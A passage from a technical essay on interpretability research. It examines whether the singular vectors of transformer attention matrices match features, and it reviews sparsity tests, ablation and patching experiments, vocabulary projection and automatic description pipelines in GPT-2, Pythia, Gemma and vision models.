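Some evidence suggests that shared directions play a part. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella's summary of their 2025 paper, describes low-dimensional "control signals" that direct attention to the first token. These signals are in the key tokens in GPT-2 and in the query tokens in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues also report that some singular vectors are nearly identical across several heads. We would expect this if many tokens share a direction, but it could also happen if several heads use the same feature. Lee found that a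 single component accounts for 72% of the variance of the scores in GPT-2's median head. A large component shared by all queries would produce this by making all the rows of the table alike, but other patterns could also produce it.

We can test for a shared query direction by splitting the query token's activation r into the average query activation on ordinary text, r̄, and the remainder, r − r̄. The terms calculated from r̄ describe a preference for certain keys that the head would have whatever the query contained. If the attention is still large and sparse with r − r̄ alone, a shared direction can't explain it. The average has to come from ordinary text, because an average over indirect object prompts would contain the features we are looking for.

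### The right subspace with arbitrary axes

Sparsity could also arise if a few singular vectors span the same subspace as the features without matching any of them. The toy-model section described a head whose two query features, x₁ and x₂, were 60° apart and whose singular vectors lay along x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. When x₁ is paired with its key feature, y₁, the score of 1 splits into two terms of 0.5. When x₁ is paired with the wrong key feature, y₂, the terms are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. If these were the only non-zero terms among 64, S would be 0.03 for the matching pair. Rotating the vectors at random would spread the terms out, so the head would pass the test even though both singular vectors are mixtures of features.

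Rotating the singular vectors in all 768 dimensions moves them out of the subspace that the head responds to, whereas rotating them within that subspace changes only the axes. Franco and colleagues describe their control as a random rotation of the matrices U and V, which could mean either. Neither version tests the individual vectors in a small matched subspace, because even a rotation within the head's 64 dimensions would spread that subspace over all of them.

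A stricter control would rotate only the few vectors that supply most of the attention. We take the left singular vectors in this group, rotate them among themselves to get new vectors u′_k, and calculate the terms as (u′_kᵀr)(u′_kᵀΩd_j). The terms have the same sum under every rotation, so every rotation splits the same attention exactly. If the original singular vectors consistently give fewer large terms than the rotated ones on prompts we did not use to choose the group, the individual axes matter; otherwise, we have evidence only for the subspace the vectors span.

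A single large term can appear even when only one of the two features matches a singular vector. Suppose the key feature lies along v₁ and the query feature is halfway between u₁ and u₂, at 45° to each. The second term is zero because the key has no component along v₂, so only the first term remains. We should therefore check the projections u_kᵀr and v_kᵀd_j separately. If only one set of projections is sparse, the result supports alignment on that side only.

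We can also look for the subspace without using singular vectors. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee and colleagues compare how queries and keys vary together when a feature is present and when it is absent, holding everything else constant. The difference gives the feature's subspace in the queries and in the keys, and its number of dimensions. If a feature has three dimensions, we would expect three terms, and it makes little sense to ask which one singular vector matches it.

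### Large terms with small singular values

In Pythia, the largest terms often belong to some of the head's smallest singular values. Franco and colleagues rightly cite this as further evidence that a few large singular values don't explain why so few terms supply most of the attention. The result also differs from the toy model, where the most important feature pairs had the largest singular values. When the toy head had too few dimensions, its least important features shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. If Pythia's heads work the same way, the vectors that supply most of the attention are the least likely to match a single feature.

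This doesn't follow automatically, because the size of a term also depends on the activations. A singular value of 0.5 gives a term of 28 if the query and key components are 8 and 7, whereas a singular value of 20 gives only 10 if they are 1 and 0.5. In a trained model, some features may be much stronger than others, so the head can respond to them with little weight.

Cone directions, in which features are crowded, would produce the same result. By Theorem 1, a head reads feature x₁ along Σ_X⁻¹x₁, and the inverse gives little weight to cone directions. A singular vector along one of them would therefore tend to have a small singular value but still supply large terms, because many activations have a large component along it.

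Projecting ordinary text onto the vector can help distinguish these possibilities. If nearly all tokens have a large component along it, a cone direction is likely. If only one recognisable kind of token does, a single strong feature is more likely. If several unrelated kinds do, that suggests features share the vector.

### Heads that should need many terms

We shouldn't expect every head to decompose sparsely, even if it works perfectly. A duplicate-token head, for example, has to detect that two tokens are the same, whatever they are. Suppose its singular values are all 1 and u_k = v_k for every k. If a token's components along the 64 vectors are Gaussian with variance 1, its score with an identical token is the sum of 64 squares, typically about 64. Its score with an unrelated token is a sum of 64 random products, typically between −8 and 8. The head separates the two cases easily, but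 only by using all its dimensions. For the identical tokens, N_recon is 64 because every term is positive. S is about 0.33, lower than the 0.41 for random products, so S alone would make this head look slightly sparser than chance.

Franco and Crovella found that duplicate-token head 3.0 in GPT-2 uses a broad set of singular vector terms. They say this doesn't contradict their hypothesis, which predicts sparsity only for heads that detect features in low-dimensional subspaces.

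But the result doesn't support alignment either. A token's identity could consist of many smaller features, such as its first letter or whether it is a name, each along its own singular vector. All of them would match when the tokens are the same, so all the terms would be large. Or the head could compare the tokens along 64 directions that don't correspond to any features. Both cases would produce the same broad set of terms.

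If we could explain every head that isn't sparse by saying that it responds to many features, no result could be evidence against alignment. We therefore have to predict from a head's function, before decomposing its attention, whether it should need few terms or many. For instance, a head that only has to recognise names should need few. If its attention were no sparser than with rotated vectors, that would be evidence against the alignment hypothesis, but the singular vectors could still match features if the tokens contain too many other features that are not perpendicular to those vectors. To check this, we could change one feature at a time, such as by swapping a name while keeping the rest of the sentence, and decompose only the resulting change in attention.

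## Testing by removing or adding the part of an activation along a singular vector

Besides observing what a head does with different prompts, we can edit an activation partway through a run and let the model continue from there. If a singular vector matches a feature, removing the activation's component along it should have much the same effect as removing the feature from the prompt, and increasing the component should act much like strengthening the feature. Edits of the same size along other directions shouldn't have these effects. In the indirect object task, for example, weakening the signal "avoid the first name" should make a name mover attend more to the first name and make the model more likely to predict it.

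### What the edit does to a head

To remove the component along u_k from a query token's activation r, we replace r with

r′ = r − (u_kᵀr) u_k.

The left singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so r′ differs from r only in its component along u_k. The score with a key s therefore loses only the term σ_k (u_kᵀr)(v_kᵀs). Setting σ_k to zero in the head's weights removes the same term for every query, so for a QK matrix, editing the weights is equivalent to editing the activations at the head's input. For an OV matrix, setting a singular value to zero changes what the head writes, so every later component receives a different activation.

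If term k supplies most of the head's attention to a token, removing u_k will lower that attention whatever u_k represents, and we can calculate by how much without running the model again. To get new evidence from the edit, we have to check whether the model's answer changes as we would expect if u_k represents the feature, and whether prompts without the feature are unaffected.

### Where to edit and what to compare with

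A local edit changes the activation only at the input of one head, which isolates that head's use of the signal. A global edit changes the output of the component that wrote the signal, so everything downstream receives the edited version, and the measured effect includes changes through other heads that may use the same direction for something else.

We also need to choose a value to replace the one we remove. Suppose nearly every token has a component of 10 along u_k, and the feature raises it to 12. Setting the component to zero removes six times as much as the feature added, and the head may behave strangely on every prompt. If we instead set it to 10, the average for ordinary text, we remove only the 2 that the feature added. We can also take the value from a prompt that differs only in the feature, which researchers call patching.

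Random directions in the whole activation space are weak controls because, on average, only 64/768 (about 8%) of their squared length lies in the subspace that affects a given head's scores in GPT-2 small. The head's other singular vectors are a stronger control. Random rotations of the vectors under test are stronger still because they stay in the subspace those vectors span. The edits along the singular vector and the control direction should also have the same length. Otherwise, the singular vector may have a larger effect only because the activation has a larger component along it.

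### How GPT-2's inhibition heads signal which name to avoid

Merullo and colleagues studied the signal from GPT-2's inhibition heads to name mover 9.9. They looked for it first in the weights, using the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2021. If activations are row vectors and W₁ acts before W₂, the score is

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that W₂ responds strongly to the directions in which W₁ writes.

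The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, since heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 singular vector terms and scored each term separately. They label the terms from zero, so 8.6.2 is the term of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value. Its score with head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's terms. The largest of 64 random Gaussian numbers is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads also had one or two terms that stood out.

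A single term always writes along the same direction. If o is the unit vector in that direction, the score becomes

CS = ‖Ωᵀo‖ / ‖Ω‖ = √(Σ σ_k² (u_kᵀo)²) / √(Σ σ_k²),

where Ω is the QK matrix of the name mover and σ_k and u_k are its singular values and left singular vectors. The score adds up contributions from all the u_k, so it can't show whether o matches one of them. If the 64 singular values were equal, every direction in the subspace that 9.9 reads would score 0.125, including an even mixture of all 64 vectors. (A random direction would score about 0.036.) The study is thus evidence about the singular vectors of OV matrices, along which heads write. The alignment hypothesis is about those of QK matrices, and testing it here would require the cosines between o and each u_k.

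To find out whether these terms matter for the task, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured an inhibition score, head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Removing the term with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, although removing one from head 7.3 had little effect. We would expect a small reduction when four heads send similar signals and only one of them loses a term.

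The inhibition score is about 0.7 in the intact model. It fell to about 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its term with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when each kept only the term with its largest singular value. The size of the singular values therefore doesn't explain why the terms selected by composition score are effective.

The clearest result came when Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one term's output direction. They used 200 prompts, half with the right name first and half with the wrong name first. Making the multiple of 8.10.1 more negative raised the inhibition score when the wrong name came first and lowered it when the right name came first. Making it more positive did the opposite. The negative end of the axis therefore means "avoid the first name" and the positive end means "avoid the second". The replacement vector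 came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, so the names can't explain these effects. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' estimate that the inhibition signal is mostly about position.

Neither random heads nor other terms of the inhibition heads switched the names in this way. Term 8.3.0 also has a high composition score with 9.9, but removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and scaling it didn't select a name by position. A high composition score therefore shows that one head can influence another, but that influence may be unrelated to the task.

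The method found no comparable channel from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5, as none of the terms stood out. This may be because an induction head has to recognise a repeat of any token, and telling 50,000 tokens apart probably takes many dimensions, whereas the signal to the name mover only has to distinguish two positions.

Even a position can need more than one vector. In another experiment, the singular vectors spanned a subspace that the model uses for position, but none of them matched "the third object". The prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one, and the model had to supply the missing one. Scaling a single term could make head 9.9 attend to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. Scaling three terms together could select the others, and each object had a wedge-shaped region in the three-dimensional space. With about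 nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up. When Merullo and colleagues set the three terms to the region for the correct object, accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%.

### Removing one head's contribution to another's attention

In 2024, Franco and Crovella ran similar tests on singular vectors of QK matrices. For each token pair that a head attended to, they selected the large positive terms of the score, projected the output of each earlier head onto the singular vectors of those terms, and called the result a signal. They then built a graph of the model with connections, or edges, from the earlier heads whose signals together made up at least 70% of the total. To test an edge, they subtracted its signal from the activation (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting), locally and globally.

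Nearly all the ablations tested reduced the model's margin for the right name. Boosting the same edges increased the margin, and stronger edges generally had larger effects. Ablations alone can't rule out that the edits worked by pushing activations outside their usual range and generally disrupting the model. The boosts do rule this out, because we would expect such disruption to reduce the margin when a signal is added as well.

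The edits were also small. The cosine between the activation before and after a local edit was usually above 0.999, and the activation's length typically changed by less than 1%, so the edit was usually at most about 5% as long as the activation. This makes general disruption even less likely, though an edit that is small compared with the whole activation can still be large compared with how much activations normally vary along that direction.

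As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the edits with an equal number of the same head's singular vectors, chosen at random from those they had not selected. These edits had much less effect. But the selection rule leaves out the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so we would expect the unselected terms to matter little for the attention score in any basis. The control therefore shows that the selection finds a part of the activation that matters, but not that singular vectors are better than other directions. To test that, we could rotate the singular vectors, apply the same selection rule to the rotated ones, and compare edits of equal length.

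### Searching for the smallest removal that stops attention

In 2025, Franco and Crovella defined a signal by the effect of removing it, and called this attention-causal communication. For a head attending to a token pair, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the pair if those components had written nothing to that subspace. The search uses the QK matrix's singular vectors and a single run of the model.

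ACC++, the refinement of this method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, searches over candidate signals, each a pair of one earlier component and one singular vector. It ranks the candidates by increasing all the attention scores together from zero to their actual values and adding up how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight along the way. This procedure, called Integrated Gradients, credits candidates for raising the attended token's score above those of competing tokens. ACC++ then removes candidates in order of rank until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It searches the query side and the key side separately.

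In a small example, a query can attend to ten tokens, and the threshold is 2.5/10 = 0.25, the setting for the indirect object task. Three candidates add 3, 1 and 0.5 to the score of one token, after the usual scaling, and all other contributions are zero. The attention weight on that token is e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 9), or 0.91. Removing the largest candidate reduces the weight to 0.33, and also removing the second largest reduces it to 0.15, below the threshold. The search then stops with two signals and leaves out the third candidate, although it also contributed to the attention.

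This produces much smaller graphs than the 2025 method. On the indirect object task, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. Most signals use a single singular vector, which is consistent with alignment, but the search favours such signals because it considers one vector at a time and stops as early as it can. Running the same search on rotated vectors would show how many signals to expect with a single vector even without alignment.

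The search selects signals whose removal lowers the attention weight below the threshold, so that drop can't count as a successful prediction. A better test is the effect on the model's answer, which the search doesn't use. Ablating and boosting ACC++ signals changed task performance more than the same edits to random signals did, while the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the edits stayed close to 1.

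In GPT-2, the signals arriving at the query of name mover 9.9 in prompts with the right name first have a negative cosine with those in prompts with the wrong name first. This also fits the experiment with 8.10.1, because we would expect it if the position signal lies largely on one axis and changes sign with the order of the names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead describes two mechanisms, one of which depends on recognising the second item of a pair. Its evidence for this comes partly from automatic descriptions of the signals. Both accounts could be true.

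### Learning which directions a task needs

Instead of removing one vector at a time, we can remove most of them at once and see whether the model still works. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi gave every singular vector term in GPT-2 small a mask value m_k between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value. They froze the model's weights and trained the masks to minimise

KL(original output ‖ masked output) + λ Σ m_k.

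The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original's. The second part pushes the masks toward zero. For OV matrices and MLP layers, they filled in the masked part with activations from an altered prompt, so that later layers would receive something close to their usual input. For QK matrices, they only scaled the terms down.

On the indirect object task, about 9% of the terms reproduced the original model's prediction on 77% of prompts, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she", 3% of the terms reproduced 86% of the predictions. On a task that requires completing a year so that it is later than a given one, 5% of the terms reproduced only 33% of the predictions.

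Ahmad, Joshi and Modi report that the learned selection reproduces the model better than selecting the largest singular values or random ones. But the masks are trained for the task, so some of their success may come from training. A mask trained equally long on rotated vectors might also find a small set that works, and comparing the two would test whether the singular vectors themselves contribute to the result.

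The mask can show that the task doesn't need a vector, even when what the vector appears to mean is relevant to the task. One term in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22, and its output direction, read as a prediction, favours "her" and "she". Its mask value is nearly zero. The component that controls the term averages 0.76 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.77 on prompts that call for "she", so the term doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

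But a mask near zero doesn't show that a vector has no role. On the task with years, one term in head 9.1 scored the relevant year highest in 91% of prompts, but its mask was near zero. Two other terms in the same head scored that year highest in nearly every prompt, and the penalty on the masks discourages keeping a third term that adds little.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also took several OV terms that distinguish "he" prompts from "she" prompts and replaced their components with the averages from the opposite kind of prompt. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values in the edit raised the rates to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five brought both to 100%. The unamplified results are better evidence of normal behaviour, because the larger edits can exceed anything the terms would normally write.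 At twenty times the normal size, the margin for "he" fell from about 2.5 to −42.

Even the unamplified edit is a limited test, because it changes the activation after the last layer, when only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. A vector that favours "she" when we read it as a prediction will raise the score of "she" when we add it there, whether or not earlier layers represent gender along it. *Beyond Components* lists the causal role of each direction as an open question.

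### Why an effect doesn't fix the angle

Suppose we remove the part of an activation along a unit vector u, and u has cosine c with a feature's unit direction w. The edit reduces w to w − cu, which has squared length 1 − c², so it removes a fraction c² of the feature's squared length. At a cosine of 0.7, it removes 49%, although the two directions are 46° apart. At 0.9 it removes 81%, and at 0.3 it removes 9%.

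Because of softmax, removing only part of a feature can cause a large drop in attention. Suppose a head reads the feature along w, and the feature adds 6 to the scaled score of one key while 19 other keys have a score of zero. The head gives the first key 96% of its attention. Removing a vector with a cosine of 0.7 with w lowers the score to 3.06 and the attention to 53%. Removing a control direction with a cosine of 0.04 would have almost no effect. The vector clearly passes the test, but many other vectors at the same angle to the feature would also pass.

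The test is even less informative about the angle if u is the head's own singular vector. A head with only one term, σuvᵀ, uses only the query's component along u. Removing that component takes away the feature's entire effect on the head, whether the cosine is 1 or 0.2. Adding vectors doesn't reveal the angle either, because adding cu to the query changes every score by the same amount as adding w.

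We can also test the match on other components that use the feature, since they may read it along different directions. If a component reads along q, the feature's effect on it is qᵀw before we remove u and qᵀw − c(qᵀu) afterwards. When u = w, the effect after removal is zero for every q, so removing u should eliminate the feature's effect on every component. If instead w = (0.71, 0.71) and u = (1, 0), removing u eliminates the feature's effect on a head that reads along (1, 0) but doesn't change its effect on a head that reads along (0, 1). So if a global edit stops one head from responding to the feature but not another, that is evidence against a close match between u and w.

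To run this test, we would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature, to measure each head's response to the feature with and without the edit. The edit would also have to come after every component that writes the feature. If the feature occupies a subspace of more than one dimension, removing any single vector would leave some of the feature in place, even if that vector lies in the subspace.

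### Edits that act through a dormant pathway

An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second coordinate, but it is zero on every ordinary prompt, so this pathway is dormant.

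Patching along (0.71, 0.71) replaces the component of (1, 0) in this direction with that of (−1, 0), which gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate has gone from 0 to −1. This makes the direction appear to carry the feature to the output, although the second coordinate doesn't carry the feature and the first, which does, doesn't affect the output. Removing the component instead gives (0.5, −0.5), which also activates the dormant pathway.

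A local edit along a single QK singular vector, u_k, avoids this problem at the head itself. u_k lies entirely in the subspace the head reads from, and removing the component along it leaves every other term unchanged, so no dormant term can become active. A global edit can still activate dormant terms in other heads, because those heads read along directions that may not be perpendicular to u_k.

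Merullo and colleagues checked their inhibition terms against this objection by patching them between prompts that differed as little as possible. This reduced the model's margin for the right name by 97.5% on average and switched its answer to the other name in 35% of cases. They compare these results with figures from Makelov and colleagues, whose baseline increased the margin by 8% and never switched the name. A vector optimised for the task reduced the margin by 111.5% and switched the name in 45.1% of cases.

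The singular vectors do almost as well as the optimised vector, but a large effect doesn't rule out the illusion, because dormant pathways also produce large effects. A better argument against the illusion is that a term of an OV matrix always writes along its own direction. If part of that direction leads into a pathway, the term already sends varying input there on ordinary prompts, so the pathway would be dormant only if other components cancelled that input. This argument is weaker when researchers scale a term well beyond its usual range.

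Researchers also disagree about when the word "illusion" is appropriate. In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition also covers explanations we would intuitively accept, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their vectors.

### When later layers compensate

If removing or adding the part of an activation along a singular vector doesn't change the model's answer, that is only weak evidence that the vector doesn't match a feature. For example, disabling GPT-2's name mover heads has little effect because backup heads take over. Franco and Crovella cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023) as earlier evidence of this self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an edit. If removing whole heads can have so little effect, removing one direction from one head's input may have none, even if the direction matches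 a feature perfectly.

In one of Franco and Crovella's own tests, local ablations of edges into the final token's query at name mover 9.6 necessarily lowered the head's attention but increased the model's margin for the right name. They cite self-repair and redundant paths as reasons an edit's effect on performance is hard to predict. If we looked only at performance, we might conclude that the signals work against the task.

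Comparing local and global edits makes redundancy easier to see. When Franco and Crovella globally removed the signals that heads 0.9 and 0.11 send to later heads, the effect was large, and it was larger still when they edited both heads together. Local edits at the receiving heads had less effect, presumably because the same information still reached the output by other paths. For some other edges, local edits had the larger effect. This can happen when a component between the two heads alters or replaces the signal after a global edit. The component can't respond to a local edit, which is made downstream of it.

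We can separate the direct effect of an edit from later compensation by holding the outputs of later components at their values from the unedited run, so that only the edited head's output changes. If the margin then falls but recovers when we let the later components change too, the vector affects the answer and later layers compensate for its loss. If the margin doesn't fall while they are held fixed, the edited head has little direct effect on the answer in that prompt, though it may still affect the answer through those components.

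## Reading the meaning of a singular vector from the inputs that activate it

Removing a vector's component from an activation can show that the model uses the direction, but not what the direction represents. To find that out, researchers rank a large collection of tokens, token pairs or image patches by their components along the vector, and a person or a language model describes what the top examples have in common. A judge then uses the description to try to tell new top examples from random ones. If the description is "first names", the judge should find that it fits most of the new top examples and few of the random ones.

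A singular vector that matches a describable feature should pass this test. Passing is weaker evidence of a match the more often vectors that match no feature also pass.

### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

A quicker method, called vocabulary projection, needs no text. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. We multiply a singular vector u by the same matrix and list the tokens with the highest values of W_U u. If these are "fire", "flame" and "burning", adding u to the final activation would make those words more likely.

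Vocabulary projection describes how a vector would affect the output, while activating contexts describe when the vector is present. These can differ, since a vector that is present on "Dr" and "Mrs" might raise the scores of surnames. The projection works best for directions that late layers write, because few later components can change them before the output. It works less well for QK matrices, because a head can use a direction to choose where to attend even if that direction does not favour any word. For example, GPT-2's inhibition heads send the signal "avoid the first name", which no list of words can express.

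Millidge and Black (2022) projected singular vectors of OV matrices and MLP weights in GPT-2 models onto the vocabulary. They judged roughly 70 to 80% of the top 50 vectors in the later blocks highly interpretable. For the MLP input weights of GPT-2 medium, they labelled 40 vectors in each of 24 layers by hand, at about three a minute, and accepted a vector if about 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. The first singular vector usually failed this test because its listed tokens were the most or least common ones. QK matrices gave much poorer results, which they attribute to attention depending more on syntax than on meaning.

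They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of each MLP layer in three sizes of GPT-2. It tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, so they used a second prompt to check its answers. About 70 to 80% of the vectors passed here too. The share that passed when labelled by hand fell as the singular values got smaller, whereas GPT-3's share stayed level. Both rates measure how often a list of words looks coherent, because the same list was used to propose the theme and to judge it.

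In later work on MLP weights, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat one singular vector in each pair as a detector of input patterns and the other as the effect it produces. They measure how much each pair contributes to the predictions of GPT-2 models. A large contribution shows that a pair matters, but not that its description is right. MLP layers don't score token pairs, so these results are only indirect evidence about the features that direct attention.

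### Image patches and image concepts

Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so colouring the patches can show what activates a vector. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed QK matrices and coloured each patch red according to its component along a left singular vector and cyan according to its component along the right one. They report that many pairs are interpretable. Some pairs connect parts of an object, and others connect related objects or the foreground with the background. This comes closer to testing the alignment hypothesis than the work on OV and MLP weights does, because it covers both sides of the attention score. But some of the published examples are hand-picked, and we can't compare "many" with the rate expected by chance.

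One of Pan and colleagues' results doesn't depend on anyone's description. They calculated the cosine between the left and right vectors of each pair, weighted by singular value. The cosine was high in early layers and generally fell in deeper ones, so early heads should attend to similar patches and later heads to dissimilar ones. Attention maps on 2,001 images, each with one odd object among similar ones, showed much the same trend in most models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) also avoids verbal labels. It sorts a head's 64 singular vector pairs by how much of their interaction comes from position and how much from content, a distinction that someone looking at cropped patches could easily miss.

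CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, which allows something like vocabulary projection with whole phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the OV matrices of CLIP's image encoder and wrote each singular vector as a positive combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. One vector's concepts were all related to red, including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". A language model rated how coherent each set of concepts was, and a second check compared the descriptions with the images closest to each vector.

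Choosing the concepts most similar to the vector gave coherent sets that reconstructed the vector poorly. Choosing concepts for reconstruction alone gave sets that reconstructed it better but were less coherent. Gentile and colleagues prefer a method that adds a bonus for concepts that resemble those already chosen. The bonus makes the sets easier to read, but some of their coherence then comes from the selection rule and would appear for a random vector too. The comparison with images is stronger evidence because the rule doesn't use those images.

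The best evidence in *From Weights to Concepts* that the descriptions are informative comes from a test on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. Removing the vectors whose descriptions mentioned backgrounds or locations raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen singular values lowered it to 45.1%. The descriptions evidently helped to find the right vectors. However, some descriptions don't name a single clear concept, such as "steel + drink", which the paper's supplement gives for one vector.

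### Automatic descriptions of attention signals

The largest test on QK matrices is in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It covers the signals that ACC++ selects because removing them stops a head from attending, on 100 prompts from the indirect object task. Each signal is a direction on either the query or the key side. The pipeline pairs it with the direction on the other side that gives the highest score, which for a single singular vector u_k is v_k. It then ranks token pairs from 10,000 texts by

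(pᵀr)(qᵀs),

where p and q are the two directions and r and s are the activations. Because this is a product, a pair with components −3 and −4 ranks as high as one with 3 and 4. The top examples can therefore come from both ends of the axis, even if the ends have different meanings.

One language model reads the 40 highest-ranking examples, each a 32-token passage with the two tokens marked, and writes a short description. Another model then judges the 20 highest-ranking examples and 20 random passages, accepting each passage whose marked tokens fit the description.

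| | Signals | Median accuracy | Median share of top examples accepted | Signals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 31% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For comparison, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* cites a median of 0.76 for SAE features. That number comes from an earlier study, so differences in models, texts and judges may explain some of the gap.

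The percentages also describe signals, not singular vectors. GPT-2 small has 9,216 pairs of singular vectors, and most signals use just one pair, so the 13,406 signals probably include many repeats, and a vector that matters in every prompt could be counted a hundred times.

### What a passing signal has shown

A signal passes if the judge accepts its description significantly more often for top examples than for random ones, according to Fisher's exact test. Suppose there are four top examples and four random ones, and the judge accepts all four top examples and one random one. There are 56 ways to choose five passages out of eight, and 4 of those ways include all the top examples. If the description had nothing to do with the ranking, the probability of a result this good would be 4/56, or about 0.07.

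With 20 passages of each kind, a much weaker description can pass. A GPT-2 signal with the median accuracy and the median acceptance rate has 17 top examples accepted, but also 9 random ones. The probability of at least 17 top examples among 26 accepted passages is

p = Σ C(20, k) · C(20, 26 − k) / C(40, 26), for k = 17 to 20,

which is about 0.009. (C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.) For Gemma, the medians correspond to 16 top examples and 12 random ones, and p is about 0.15.

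If thousands of signals were tested at p < 0.05, many would pass by chance, so the pipeline limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the signals that pass, to 5% within each layer. Under the usual procedure, the cutoff for p is 0.05 times the share of signals that pass, or about 0.03 if that share is 63%. The GPT-2 signal would pass easily, although the judge marked nearly half of the random passages as fitting its description. "Interpretable" here means only that a description does better than chance, so the 5% limit doesn't imply that 95% of the descriptions are accurate.

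Even the claim that a description does better than chance is slightly too strong, because the 20 top examples are among the 40 from which the first model wrote the description. A description scores higher if it picks up an accidental similarity among those passages. New examples would prevent this, especially if they came from other documents. Fisher's test also assumes that the examples are independent, but four of the ten published examples for a signal from inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 seem to come from the same computer program.

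The description of that signal is "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". Its examples include numbered variables, mathematical subscripts and the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2, but no people. The signal came from a prompt in which the right answer was the second of two names. The description fits that task even though it is based on very different texts, which makes it stronger evidence than a description that only mentions names.

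### Tilted, mixed and incomplete descriptions

The examples with the largest components along a vector can all contain a feature even when the vector is far from the feature's direction. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a feature of strength 10, and the rest of each activation has length 20 and a random direction in 768 dimensions. The random part typically contributes about 0.7 to the component along any vector, and at most about 3.5 across a million tokens. The feature adds 10 along a vector that matches it perfectly and 5 along a vector at 60° to it. For both vectors, the 40 tokens with the largest components all contain the feature, so we would expect equally good descriptions and scores for the two vectors.

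A vector that mixes several features can also pass this test. If a vector lies halfway between features for cats and cars, about half of its top examples will involve cats and the other half cars. Suppose the first model describes the vector as "everyday things", and the judge accepts all 20 top examples and 4 random ones. The accuracy is 0.90 and p is less than one in a million. If the description is "cats" instead, the judge might accept 10 top examples and no random ones. The accuracy is then 0.75, almost the SAE median, and p is about 0.0002. Both descriptions pass, but the first is vague and the second leaves out half of what the vector responds to. A vector is particularly likely to be a mixture if its singular value is close to its neighbour's.

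A description that fits every top example may not specify exactly when an attention head responds. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined whole attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head had three unrelated behaviours, including attending between the two tokens of years such as 1776. From the examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they changed only the year in a sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

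They tested another head on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Yet many of the head's top examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit this pattern. Testing a description on newly written inputs can therefore confirm a specific prediction but leave much of the head's behaviour unexplained. The same approach would work for a singular vector, by measuring the component along that vector instead of the attention weight.

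### When no description fits

A failed description doesn't show that a vector matches no feature. The feature may have no simple name, or its meaning may not be visible in the marked tokens. In one of Luger and colleagues' examples, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the "a", because the text was about a trip there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who saw only the marked words would have called the example random, although the head was responding to something easy to name.

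The rates may also be lower for Pythia and Gemma because both, unlike GPT-2, use rotary position encoding. With this encoding, a fixed vector in ACC++ may detect a feature at some positions and miss it at others. But the three models differ in many other ways, such as Gemma's much larger size.

### Descriptions of directions that match nothing

Getting some description of a signal is easy. The ACC++ pipeline instructed its first model to describe a signal only if it was more than 90% certain. It declined for fewer than 1% of signals in each model studied, yet 37 to 69% of signals later failed the test.

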